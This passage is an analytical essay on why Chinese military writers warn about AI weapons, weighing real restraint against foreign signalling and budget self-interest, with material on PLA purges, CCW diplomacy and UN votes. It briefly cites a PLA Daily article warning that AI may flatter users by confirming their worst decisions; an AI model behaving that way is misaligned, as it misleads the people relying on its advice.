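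But commanders can worry about a weapon and still field it, because they compare it with what they would have without it. Suppose a force with AI drones would destroy 60 enemy vehicles in a battle and lose 10 of its own, five of them to its own drones. Without the drones, it would destroy 30 and lose 20. A commander interested only in winning would regret the five losses but still use the drones, and could write a sincere article about the danger of friendly fire. Self-interest rules out weapons that do a force more harm than good. That may be a low standard, and it gets lower if the enemy has drones and the force would otherwise have none.

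The best answer to this calculation is that averages can mislead. Drones that run the same software share its faults, so an enemy who finds a way to fool one may be able to fool them all in a single battle, instead of causing losses spread across many. An army that understood this would want far more evidence than a good average score, including trials against people who are trying hard to defeat the system. Some of the Chinese papers on adversarial samples and data tampering show an understanding of this risk.

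The PLA also has reason to be patient while it is at peace. Blasko and Gunnell argue that its leaders would prefer to stick to a modernization schedule that ends in 2049 and to achieve their aims without war. An army that expects years of peace loses fairly little by testing a drone for another year, but waiting becomes riskier as war approaches. Blasko expects that if deterrence failed, the PLA would fight with the capabilities at hand, combining old weapons with new. Its restraint could therefore be real in 2026 and still disappear when foreign governments most needed to rely on it.

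The leadership also seems to see hesitation as a fault to correct. According to Blasko, a prominent criticism of some commanders is that they "do not dare" to use the "new-type combat forces" assigned to them, or are unwilling or unable to. In January 2019 the CMC issued an opinion suggesting that honest mistakes should not damage the careers of officers who took the initiative. The opinion dealt with reform and training, not with accepting weapons, and an officer might need such protection to report a failed test. Still, its purpose was to encourage risk-taking.

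Concern about a weapon's reliability can lead to less human control over it. Bresnick found authors who feared that jamming would cut the link between a drone and its operator. Some of them recommended giving the drones more autonomy so that losing the link would matter less, but this would also make the drones harder to stop. On the restraint reading, we would expect them to advise against fielding such drones instead.

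### Party control in both directions

The party works hard to keep the PLA obedient. From the company upward, a commander and a political officer share responsibility for everything their unit does, and the political officer's job includes ideological training. It is hard to see how a political officer could supervise an algorithm whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A weapon that fires without orders might also start a war the party does not want, and software that gave orders to troops would exercise a power the party reserves for itself.

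Some evidence suggests that the party applies this thinking to machines. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. Scientists at the National Defense University built an "AI commander" that leads virtual wars and imitates the experience and personality of human commanders, but it is not allowed to leave their laboratory. Such a prohibition is much closer to a fielding standard than any newspaper article is. But it applies to software that commands, and we can infer little from it about a drone that takes orders from a human and then finds its own target.

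Party control can also favour machines, because software has no patron and cannot be bribed or drawn into a conspiracy. A leader who trusts software more than officers may want to give it some of their decisions. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, raises the possibility that the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers if high-level corruption persists. Nouwens also notes that PLA researchers think such command is a distant prospect, partly because of political risk and poor reliability.

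Incompetence could have the same effect as disloyalty. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes China as already turning to AI wargaming and predictive models to make up for its lack of combat experience. Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued from procurement records in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command. According to Lim, they thought the leaders might use decision support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

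The purges have made this more than a theoretical possibility. They removed Miao Hua, who ran the Political Work Department, in October 2025, and reached Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli the following January. By August 2026 the Joint Staff Department had no chief, for the first time since the Cultural Revolution, and only two of the five theatre commands had a full general in charge. Lim cites one estimate that barely a fifth of key posts had a permanent holder. Zhang had warned publicly in 2009 that the gap between the PLA and foreign militaries was growing daily because the PLA had not fought for so long, and he later headed the department that develops its weapons. Some analysts think that he and Liu clashed with Xi by arguing that real joint capability could not be built to a political timetable. Outsiders don't know whether that is why they fell. If it is, Xi removed two men who were willing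 to say that the force was not ready.

One of Lim's two replies to the idea that machines will replace distrusted officers is that almost nothing in PLA Daily supports it. If substitution is happening, the leadership is imposing it against the military's stated position, and Lim doubts that it will work. This is good evidence that the PLA has not publicly accepted substitution, but it offers limited protection against it, because Xi chairs the body that owns the newspaper and could presumably have the position changed. He has had eight years to do so and has not, which is some evidence that the restraint is real.

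Lim's other reply is that the data may be unreliable. Software that advises a commander draws on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a motive to falsify those reports. The CMC knows about the falsification, since disciplinary regulations it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". A leader who installs the software to escape unreliable officers may therefore get confident advice based on their false reports. This is a strong reason to be careful with decision support systems. As Lim recognizes, it applies much less to target recognition and other systems that learn mainly from sensors, so it gives the PLA little reason to hold back a drone.

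Much of the disagreement is about which human should be in control. Officers who write that the commander decides are mostly defending the judgment of people in the field. Xi might care just as much about human control but want that control for himself. The officers' view suggests that a local operator should approve each drone strike. Xi's might require only that the drone obey headquarters and that no local officer be able to redirect it. These standards are strict in different ways, so a drone could meet one and fail the other.

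The purges could also make testers more lenient or more demanding, depending on whether they think a delay or a failure is more likely to end their careers. An engineer who is afraid of disappointing a superior may report that a drone works when it doesn't. But investigators are now looking for false reports, and an engineer who approves a drone that later fails in front of Xi may be in worse trouble than one who asked for another six months of trials.

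## The case that the warnings are aimed at foreign audiences

Governments sometimes publish warnings to influence foreign audiences. On this reading, Chinese texts describe AI weapons as dangerous and in need of human control because China benefits when other countries believe it holds that view.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, set out the standard way of thinking about such statements in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). States often have a motive to misrepresent their intentions, so a listener should ask whether an insincere state could have said the same thing just as easily. If it could, the statement is cheap talk. A costly signal is a statement or act that a state would be reluctant to make if it did not mean it. Fearon distinguished two kinds. A state can sink costs by spending resources it will not get back, as when it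 mobilizes an army, or tie its hands with a public promise that it would suffer for breaking.

Suppose a reputation for responsibility is worth 3 points to China's leaders (the numbers are invented), and leaders who favour lax standards value drones that strike without human approval at more than 3. Leaders lose nothing by giving a speech in favour of human approval, so strict and lax leaders will both give one. Signing a treaty with inspectors is riskier for leaders who plan to cheat, because they may be exposed. If exposure would lose them 10 points, lax leaders gain by signing and cheating only while the chance of exposure is below 30 per cent. Above that they do better to refuse, so a signature becomes good evidence that China means to comply.

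Inspectors would struggle to verify human approval, though. The same drone can often fly with the approval step switched on or off in its software, so inspecting it in its crate might reveal very little. Even a signed treaty could therefore be a weak signal of how the weapons will be fielded, and a speech is a weaker signal than a treaty.

### What China could gain

China gains if its rivals slow down in fielding AI weapons. An American official who wants two more years of trials can point out that even the Chinese think these weapons are unreliable. Rules on human approval could also favour China, even if they applied equally to everyone on paper, because they might constrain a country with an inquisitive press and legislature more than they constrain the PLA, which discloses almost nothing.

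China also gains if other states see it as responsible. More than 150 governments have voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, many of them in the developing world, where China wants influence. In a working paper for a UN arms treaty, China (2025) set out its position on military AI directly after a paragraph on its help clearing landmines in more than 40 countries. The paper also promotes Xi's Global Governance Initiative. The contrast with an American government that resists binding rules may matter more to these governments than anything China says about its own drones.

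Finally, China might want foreigners to overestimate its weaknesses. Pentagon planners who read that Chinese networks lack combat data and that unmanned boats lack robust standards may conclude that the PLA's AI is years from being useful, and fail to prepare for a war in which the PLA uses it.

This last gain is hard to reconcile with deterrence. If China wants to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, it needs American planners to think its weapons work, and a PLA that pretends to be weak may invite the intervention it hopes to prevent. Complaining that its own weapons are unreliable therefore puts deterrence at risk, which by Fearon's logic makes the complaint more believable. A promise that humans will always be in control carries little or no such risk, so insincere writers would find it much easier to issue warnings about control than about reliability.

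The warnings could be aimed at foreign audiences even if all of their hundreds of authors are sincere. The authorities behind PLA Daily could approve the warnings that help China abroad and hold back the rest. Official translators may also adjust the message for foreigners, as when Xinhua added "rigorous" to Xi's July 2026 call for testing, but a single adjective may only reflect habit.

### What China has told other governments

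China has set out its position mainly in papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus. In a position paper on regulating military uses of AI, submitted in December 2021, China urged states to keep weapons under human control, ensure that people could halt them at any time, and avoid using immature technologies that might do serious harm. It also asked them not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, which most readers would take as a reference to the United States.

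The advice about immature technology is the closest of these points to a fielding standard. But it gives no measure of maturity, and nobody has the job of judging whether a weapon is mature. China was also advising all states, not describing how the PLA accepts weapons.

A 2022 working paper was more specific. In Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of Cambridge explains that China would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must have all five of these traits:

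- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, and people cannot intervene.
- Nobody can terminate its mission once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves in ways that people do not control.

The ban applies only to weapons that meet every condition. A drone might, for example, fly to a district, search for armoured vehicles and attack whatever it recognises as one, without human approval. In the basic version, an operator can call it back by radio. A cheaper version has no radio. A third also has no radio, and its recognition software is so poor that it attacks buses and ambulances as readily as tanks.

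| Condition | Drone with a radio | Drone without a radio | Faulty drone without a radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention possible | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate | No | No | Yes |
| Evolves without control | No | No | No |
| Prohibited as "unacceptable" | No | No | No |

The faulty drone falls outside the proposed ban because its software doesn't change after it leaves the factory. International law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and China is a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that spells out that rule. The proposed ban therefore covers much less than the law that already binds China. A weapon with all five traits would also endanger the army that launched it, so China would give up almost nothing by renouncing it.

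The other half of the proposal, which covers weapons outside the ban, could be stricter. China says these weapons need "appropriate" human involvement, and its delegates insist that the weapons must stay "always under human control". Any meaningful reading of those words would rule out the faulty drone. But Mako thinks they better fit a supervisor who watches the machine and may step in than an operator who approves each strike. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must also review the legality of its new weapons, but it reveals very little about how it does so.

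PLA Daily has sometimes called for stricter limits than China's diplomats have. An article that calls for commanders to make the final decisions leaves less room for autonomy than a ban covering only weapons that meet all five of its conditions. This is hard to explain if the newspaper's warnings are mainly aimed at foreign audiences, since one would expect the stricter language in Geneva.

China restated its position on 27 November 2025, when the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control. The CCW working paper has the same date. AI is the main subject of only one of its nine numbered paragraphs. China wrote there that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law and that states should strive to minimize collateral casualties. It endorsed "a balanced approach to legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" in arms control generally.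 The paper contains no error rate, number of trials or test that a weapon must pass.

Jiang Bin made the defence ministry's statement of March 2026 in answer to a question about American military AI. According to China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), which carries Xinhua's English report, Jiang said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway". He also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue absolute military dominance. He objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", but an officer could argue that the effect of nearly any decision support system is not excessive.

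Jiang's sentence about "all relevant weapon systems" does constrain China slightly. If a Chinese drone killed people without an operator's approval, foreign governments would quote the sentence. But the only penalty would be embarrassment, which great powers can usually withstand, and China would face it only if it lost the argument about what human control means.

### Votes and summits

Since 2023, UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons have given China an easy way to support controls, because they are not binding. The votes below are from the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, except those for 2024, which are from the full Assembly.

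| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Did not vote against |

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists China among the states that abstained in 2023. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists China as abstaining again in 2024, when only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, according to the United Nations tally.

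The record for 2025 is less clear. Mako reports that China abstained in committee while the United States and Russia voted against the resolution. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. However, the UN library's catalogue entry for UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists both China and Russia as additional sponsors. This is probably a cataloguing error, since Russia is unlikely to have sponsored a text it had opposed less than four weeks earlier, and Mako's account is more reliable.

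China's preference for discussing these weapons in the CCW, which it calls the most appropriate forum, could explain why it abstained in 2024, when the resolution set up a separate forum, but it is a poor explanation for its abstention in 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), that year's resolution did not require further consultations outside the CCW. It called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The campaign, which wants a treaty, called this a modest approach.

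China's stated reason for caution is timing. In October 2025 it told the First Committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Mako explains that this means after states agree on definitions and scope. Any member of a body that works by consensus can withhold that agreement, so China can support a treaty in principle indefinitely while helping to decide whether negotiations ever begin.

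China has behaved similarly at the summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which take place outside the UN. China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint from the Seoul summit in 2024. Both countries declined to sign the final declaration at A Coruña in February 2026.

These refusals count against the view that China simply wants to look good. A government interested only in its image would have voted for every resolution and signed every declaration, since none of them was binding. China evidently thinks that even non-binding statements could be used against it later, or it cares a great deal about which forum produces them. Its endorsements may therefore be slightly more informative than statements that carry no consequences. But China tends to avoid the more specific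 commitments, and it would have less reason to do so if the PLA already met strict standards.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference offered a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which was more serious. The CCW's expert group had prepared for this in early September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining such weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group works by consensus, which means China did not block the text. Agreement on definitions was also one of China's conditions for negotiating.

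In late October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol, a new binding part of the CCW treaty, by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, discussed the proposal alongside that week's vote in the First Committee, where 163 countries called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed the resolution.

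The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament diplomacy, recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", and delegates later reduced it to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

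States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but had not settled its legal force. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report in Arab News, described this as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, the 2028 deadline is for a report by government experts, and any rules they propose could be optional.

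China does not appear among the obstructors. Løvold blames Russia and the United States. Citing Politico, Stanciuc lists the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as also resisting binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarizes the most direct account of China's position, a Guardian report that China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. China then accepted the weaker mandate, which the conference could adopt only if every party accepted it.

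A government that supports a protocol wants the rules, while one that expresses only "willingness" may just be promising to attend the negotiations. Neither position would have committed China to any particular text, because the negotiations would also have run by consensus, so China could have vetoed the result.

Russia further reduced the risk to China of supporting a binding protocol. It had blocked the agenda on the first day, so nobody in the room could have thought a veto unlikely. Suppose China would lose 10 points from a binding protocol and gain 1 from showing support for one. If Chinese diplomats put the chance of a Russian veto at 95 per cent, the expected loss from supporting the protocol is only half a point, so China gains by supporting it even if it dislikes the treaty. Without a likely Russian veto, the same support might have been a good signal that China wanted the protocol.

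A more generous interpretation is that China was sincere. It had said that it would negotiate once states agreed on definitions, and after they made progress on definitions in September, it was reportedly willing to go further in November. China deserves some credit for not using its old objection as an excuse. But an insincere government could have done the same with Russia in the room, and the conference ended without China having to choose.

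### The warnings in Chinese

The evidence that China's diplomats signal to foreigners has little bearing on whether an engineer's paper about adversarial samples is meant for them. Most warnings about reliability are in Chinese, and many appear in technical journals that few diplomats read, in articles on small-sample learning and datasets for testing missiles. A writer trying to influence the US Congress would probably choose another subject and would certainly write in English.

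Blasko's work on the PLA's self-criticism offers the best reply to the theory that the criticism is meant to deceive foreigners. The harsh assessments that soldiers study in Chinese are missing from the defence white papers that China writes for foreigners. If Beijing wanted foreigners to believe that its officers could not command, it would probably include these assessments in the documents it translates for them. A false campaign in PLA Daily would also mislead the PLA's own troops for years in order to deceive whichever foreign analysts happened to read it.

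Chinese writing on AI has a similar division. China's CCW paper and Jiang Bin's statement cover human control, law and responsibility. They don't mention scarce combat data, missing standards for unmanned boats or a naval academy that keeps records on paper. The official texts for foreigners include the warnings that make China look responsible and omit the ones that make the PLA look incompetent. Under the signaling reading, we would expect this pattern if China cares about its reputation and the opposite if it is feigning weakness.

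A defender of the deception theory can answer that Chinese authors know foreigners read their work, which is surely true. Western research centres have published studies of their papers, and foreign newspapers sometimes report on a PLA Daily commentary within days. In 2026, neither an engineer writing in Chinese nor the censor can assume that only Chinese engineers will read the result.

But a writer can know that foreigners may read a text without writing it for them. The Pentagon's testing office publishes annual reports on the faults of American weapons, and Chinese analysts presumably read them closely. Few people conclude that the office writes to deceive Beijing. Its main readers are members of Congress and officials who need to know what is broken.

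Authors who know that foreigners read their work are also likely to leave things out. An engineer who described exactly how to fool a Chinese missile's guidance would help the enemy and might end their own career. It is safer to describe the fault in general terms or present it as a problem that all countries share. If authors do this, the published complaints may understate the PLA's problems, whereas the deception theory requires exaggeration. Bresnick's caution about censorship applies here, since no one outside China can tell which faults the authors omitted.

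The defender's answer works better for PLA Daily. Its editors can expect an article saying that AI cannot replace commanders to make headlines abroad, and they may welcome this. But they show little sign of choosing articles to suit foreign readers. In late November 2026, the month when China was presenting itself as willing to negotiate in Geneva, PLA Daily printed Zhang Xicheng's commentary comparing preparation for AI-driven war to a race for the buzzer. Editors trying to persuade foreigners of Chinese restraint would have held that article back for a few weeks.

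Signaling to foreign audiences is a good explanation for the CCW papers, Jiang's remarks and the air force's talk in Zhuhai of peaceful development. China would have good reason to issue all of them whether its testing was strict or lax, so they should barely change anyone's estimate of its fielding standards. The same goes for most of the articles about American AI. PLA Daily may also stress human command partly for foreign readers, but it prints that message mainly for officers, and China would find it harder to quietly drop a promise to its own officers than one made to diplomats in Geneva.

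The technical papers are hard to explain as signals to foreign audiences, and so is the PLA Daily article on sycophancy, which warned Chinese users that AI might confirm their worst decisions. Such texts are much more likely to describe problems their writers believe are real. Those beliefs may not lead to strict testing, because an engineer who complains in Chinese about poor test sites may be writing for the officials who fund those sites.

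## The case that the warnings serve interests inside the Chinese system

An institute that points out a gap in data, sensors or testing is often the one the state would pay to fill it. Suppose a missile institute publishes a paper saying that China has no standard dataset for testing AI-guided missiles. Planners read it and add the dataset to next year's list of research tasks. Several institutes bid, and the missile institute has an advantage because it defined the problem. It wins the money, builds the dataset, and two years later publishes a paper on what the dataset lacks. Nobody has lied, but the institute would have published the first paper whether the PLA's acceptance boards were strict or lax, as long as funding for datasets was available.

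Some Chinese funding rules, though sensible, reward whoever describes a problem first. In its 2022 call for projects on smart sensors (*“智能传感器”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南及“揭榜挂帅”榜单*), the Ministry of Science and Technology said that a project's leader should in principle be the person who proposed its main research idea. Research institutes, universities and companies could apply, but government bodies and the officials who manage such programmes could not. These rules cover civilian research, and outsiders can see much less of how the military chooses its projects.

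### Who writes the papers and who wins the contracts

Many authors in Bresnick's sample work for organisations that could gain in this way. Apart from the PLA's own schools, the most common employers are institutes of three state arms companies: CETC (electronics), CASC (rockets and missiles) and NORINCO (weapons for land forces).

| Affiliation | Count | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology | 14 | PLA |
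| Northwest Institute of Mechanical & Electrical Engineering | 6 | NORINCO |
| Key Laboratory of Data Link Technology | 5 | CETC |
| China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology | 4 | CETC |
| Dalian Naval Academy | 4 | PLA |
| Shanghai Mechanical-Electronic Engineering Institute | 4 | CASC |
| Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Institute | 4 | CASC |

The figures probably count authors rather than papers, since those for the five company institutes add up to 23 and the whole defence industry produced only 16 of the papers.

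*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 PLA award notices from 2023 and 2024. The same three companies won more AI-related contracts in these notices than any other state-owned firms. Of the 15 most successful bidders, 11 were state firms or research institutions tied to the defence sector. Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. But a firm that does well on a small public contract may then be invited to bid for work that the PLA doesn't advertise.

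The authors' employers could therefore have benefited. That doesn't show that any paper led to a contract, and companies this large would appear near the top of almost any list of Chinese defence suppliers.

### A sensor official asks for help

Guo Yuansheng, a vice-chairman of the China Sensors and IoT Industry Alliance, is Bresnick's main source on the weakness of China's sensor industry. In a January 2020 article, Guo wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the quality of the best foreign ones, that Chinese firms had trouble breaking into the market, and that competition with the United States would make it "impossible" for them to obtain the most advanced technology from abroad. Guo proposed an industrial policy to fund companies working on the semiconductors, ceramics, polymers and optical fibres that go into advanced sensors. The complaint was thus part of a request for money for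 the industry Guo represents, though an analyst could quote it as evidence that Chinese drones sense their surroundings poorly.

Guo made the request in more detail in July 2020, in a series that the trade newspaper China Electronics News, 中国电子报 (2020), ran on the sensor industry's prospects under the coming five-year plan. He wrote that the industry was short of people, money, technology, markets and attention. He wanted the state to support sensors as it supported chips and displays, with dedicated funds, tax relief and help with market access. He also proposed a Chinese "Sensor Valley" that would produce 50 billion yuan of basic products.

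Guo also thought that some customers were too demanding. He complained that their harsh extra conditions and complicated procedures discouraged Chinese companies, and that buyers in monopoly industries chose much more expensive foreign sensors to avoid blame if something went wrong. He was writing about customers in general and did not mention the PLA, but an acceptance board also sets conditions and procedures for its suppliers. A supplier can admit that its industry's products are poor and still want buyers to demand less, so a warning of this kind may come from someone who would prefer a laxer fielding standard.

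For 2023, MOST (2023) planned 35 smart-sensor tasks with 476 million yuan of central funding (about $66 million), as part of a programme to make core sensors in several key industries largely independent of foreign suppliers by 2025. Guo's articles may have had nothing to do with this funding, because American export controls gave the ministry enough reason to provide it. For every yuan of central funding, projects on shared core technologies had to raise at least 1.5 yuan from other sources, and demonstration projects at least 2.5.

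In June 2025 Guo was still warning that China could fall further behind the West in sensors and asking for more support, China Electronics News reported. He now cited the United States, which he said had budgeted $6.9 billion a year for sensor research since 2010. An industry that keeps asking for support after receiving state money may be exaggerating the gap, or it may still be behind.

The second explanation looks at least partly right. In August 2026 China Electronics News reported that the domestic share of industrial-grade MEMS sensors, which have microscopic moving parts on a chip, was below 15 per cent, and that China still imported core components such as automotive lidar. A trade newspaper has its own reasons to stress such figures, but Bresnick also found complaints about sensors in papers on armoured vehicles and underwater warfare, whose authors presumably had less reason to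 promote the sensor industry. Guo was probably right about the sensors, but nothing in Guo's articles shows whether the PLA would turn down a drone because its sensors were poor.

### A standards engineer asks for standards

Another of Bresnick's sources is closer to weapons testing. He bases his finding that standards for intelligent weapons were at an early stage on a single paper, Xu Chenhua's *智能化武器装备标准体系框架研究* (2020), which he cites in seven of his notes on standards and testing. The paper sets out a framework for organising these standards and recommends which ones to develop. Xu worked at the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology and at CETC's standardization research centre.

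Staff at a standards centre are well placed to know which standards are missing, but their jobs depend on other people agreeing that those standards are missing. CETC also has an interest, because it sells equipment to the PLA and would have to meet any standards its own centre helped write. It might therefore want standards that its products already meet but that are detailed enough to keep rivals out.

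### Counting requests as worries

Bresnick counts recommendations as signs of concern. An engineer who thinks that missile testing is poor may dare to write only that China should build a better test site, and a stricter rule would miss that worry. But Bresnick's rule also counts an engineer who has no particular worry and would like to build the test site, and his data cannot distinguish the two. He says that "in some cases" authors made recommendations without identifying a shortcoming, but does not say how many. The problem is probably worst for testing, where he found more detail on what to build than on what was wrong.

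Bresnick also trusts the papers because their authors were writing for Chinese specialists. This does little to rule out advocacy, since the people who review Chinese research proposals are often Chinese specialists too. They would notice a false claim about neural networks, but might struggle to judge whether a real gap is as urgent as the applicant claims. Self-interest is therefore more likely to distort the importance an author gives a fault than the description of it.

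Some of the papers make recommendations that would earn money for someone other than their writers. Researchers from the Dalian Naval Academy who complained that the military keeps data on paper recommended working with commercial data-processing firms, partly to cut the military's costs. It is hard to see what the academy would earn from this. Both examples that Bresnick lists under "controllability" come from papers on law, one of them in the *Journal of Karamay*. Their writers had no drones or test ranges to sell. They were probably also far removed from any acceptance board, so the writers with the least financial motive may have the least influence over fielding.

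We can learn a little about the PLA even from a self-interested request, because applicants ask for what they expect someone to fund. If nobody in the military cared about testing, an institute would do better to propose a faster drone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that institutes would ask for test sites with probability 0.5 under strict standards and 0.4 under lax ones. An analyst who gave strict standards a 30 per cent chance should raise that to about 35 per cent after seeing such a request.

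### Budgets and the "problem show"

The PLA as a whole also has to justify its spending. It uses the "Two Incompatibles" formula to describe itself as not yet modern or capable enough for its tasks. In *The "Two Incompatibles" and PLA Self-Assessments of Military Capability*, Blasko (2013) suggests that the formula may help the PLA argue inside the government for further increases in the defence budget. He illustrates this by quoting an April 2013 PLA Daily article that praised the military's progress, described a major gap between China and the leading militaries, and called for faster modernization. He makes the point in one cautious sentence, cites no budget document, and thinks the formula's purpose is to motivate the troops.

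A military that wanted money would mostly complain about problems that money can fix. Many of the formulas that Blasko studied don't fit that pattern well. A bigger budget won't obviously help an officer who cannot judge a situation, and doubts about the PLA's loyalty to the party don't help justify a request for funds. Complaints about missing sensors, datasets and test sites fit much better. The budget motive may therefore explain more of the technical warnings about AI than of the self-criticism that Blasko studied.

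A comparable American case is from the late 1950s, when the US Air Force greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, while the US Army and Navy gave lower estimates. The Air Force would have received much of the money for catching up. Its officers may well have believed their own figures, which is one reason this kind of inflation is hard to detect from the texts alone. Exaggerating a rival's strength is also safer than exaggerating one's own weakness, because it doesn't require anybody to admit failure.

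People may also report faults to please their superiors, with no money involved, as in the "problem show" that Blasko described. In an August 2018 headline, PLA Daily complained of problems that units listed but did not correct.

Military AI has many faults that officers could point out for show. An officer who writes that neural networks are hard to explain is repeating what specialists everywhere accept. He blames no one in the PLA and can make the same point again next year. If testers do the same, a report on a new drone could list twelve weaknesses and still recommend the drone. A superior, and perhaps a foreign analyst, would see the list as a sign of rigour.

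Bresnick counted recommendations because he assumed that criticism is dangerous, but in the problem show that Blasko describes, units expected a reward for it. Both can be right, because it is safe to name a fault that everyone already knows about and much riskier to name one that embarrasses a particular general. A complaint about a specific Chinese failing should therefore count for more than another general warning about black-box AI.

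### Officers and the software that might replace them

Officers have their own stake in the claim that AI cannot replace commanders. Software that drafts plans and compares options does work that staff officers now do, and officers' authority depends partly on their units needing their judgment. Lim interprets Xi's purges and the turn to AI as products of the same distrust of human commanders. If PLA officers see it the same way, those who write that commanders are irreplaceable are also defending their own careers.

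PLA Daily defends commanders by pointing to the responsibility they bear. Many professions defend themselves this way, and they are often partly right. But fear of the recent purges cannot be the original reason for the newspaper's position, because Lim found it calling humans the "leading factor" in war as early as 2018.

Officers protecting their position would be strict about software in headquarters and fairly relaxed about autonomy in weapons. A system that recommends where to send a brigade does work that the brigade's staff would otherwise do, whereas a drone that finds its own targets after a colonel has launched it doesn't reduce the colonel's power and may even add to it. Officers might object to a drone that takes its orders directly from Beijing, but their reason would have little to do with how often it hits the wrong vehicle.

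Self-interest can still produce rules that people follow. Airline pilots benefit from rules that require two people in the cockpit, and the second pilot is there on every flight whatever the union's motives. If officers sit on acceptance boards, their wish to stay in charge could be more reliable than an ethical principle at keeping out software that bypasses commanders. But they would need enough power to refuse the software, and the purges have made refusal more dangerous.

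### Why not promise a breakthrough?

Institutes don't have to write about problems to get money. According to a news story on Magzter, the Chinese military gave Shanghai Jiao Tong University a contract to develop the maritime "kill web" it had proposed, a network linking many sensors to many weapons. The university signed 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024. Its other tasks included tracking fast-moving targets and quickly generating designs for underwater drones. The military evidently pays for promising capabilities. If optimistic work attracts funding at least as well as warnings do, researchers who write warnings may do so simply because they are worried.

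This objection is a good one when the author's employer makes weapons. An institute that develops guns or missiles gains little by telling customers that intelligent weapons are unreliable, unless it can also offer a fix. The objection is much weaker for a standards centre, which has no weapons to offer the PLA and has to persuade it that standards are needed. Many authors also combine warnings with optimism, as a funding pitch usually must, because it needs both a serious problem and a confident promise to solve it. Bresnick's sample includes a paper called "Data Link 2.0: The Victory Maker of Intelligent War", and Guo described a sensor industry short of nearly everything before adding that building it up would not really be difficult.

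Successful advocacy could also make strict testing more likely by lowering its cost. Suppose each live trial of the imaginary drone described earlier costs 20,000 yuan. The 3,000 trials needed to support an error rate of one in 1,000 would then cost 60 million yuan for one set of conditions, and a board with a deadline would be tempted to stop after 100. If an institute wins funding for a dedicated range and cuts the cost per trial to 2,000 yuan, the full series would cost 6 million. McFaul and colleagues found that the PLA already buys some test and evaluation technology.

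Once the test range exists, its staff will want work for it, so they will have good reason to argue that new drones should be required to undergo testing there, and that 3,000 trials are better than 100. Engineers who exaggerated the need for testing could end up enforcing it. But if the company that builds the drones owns the range, the staff will also have a reason to pass the drones.

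## What evidence could tell the three readings apart

An author's motive for writing a warning is not enough to show how well the warning predicts what the PLA will do. An engineer might sincerely fear that an unreliable drone will attack Chinese ships, but the warning predicts nothing if nobody who buys drones reads the engineer's paper. A sales pitch for a test range can correctly predict strict testing if the range's staff later insist that every new drone be tested there.

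Officers can also be prominent in the media without influencing policy. According to RAND's *Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea* (2015), PLA commentators had little impact on China's policy toward North Korea, so American and South Korean analysts should be wary of overemphasizing what they write. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* says that outsiders struggle to tell well-informed Chinese experts from those who merely publish a lot.

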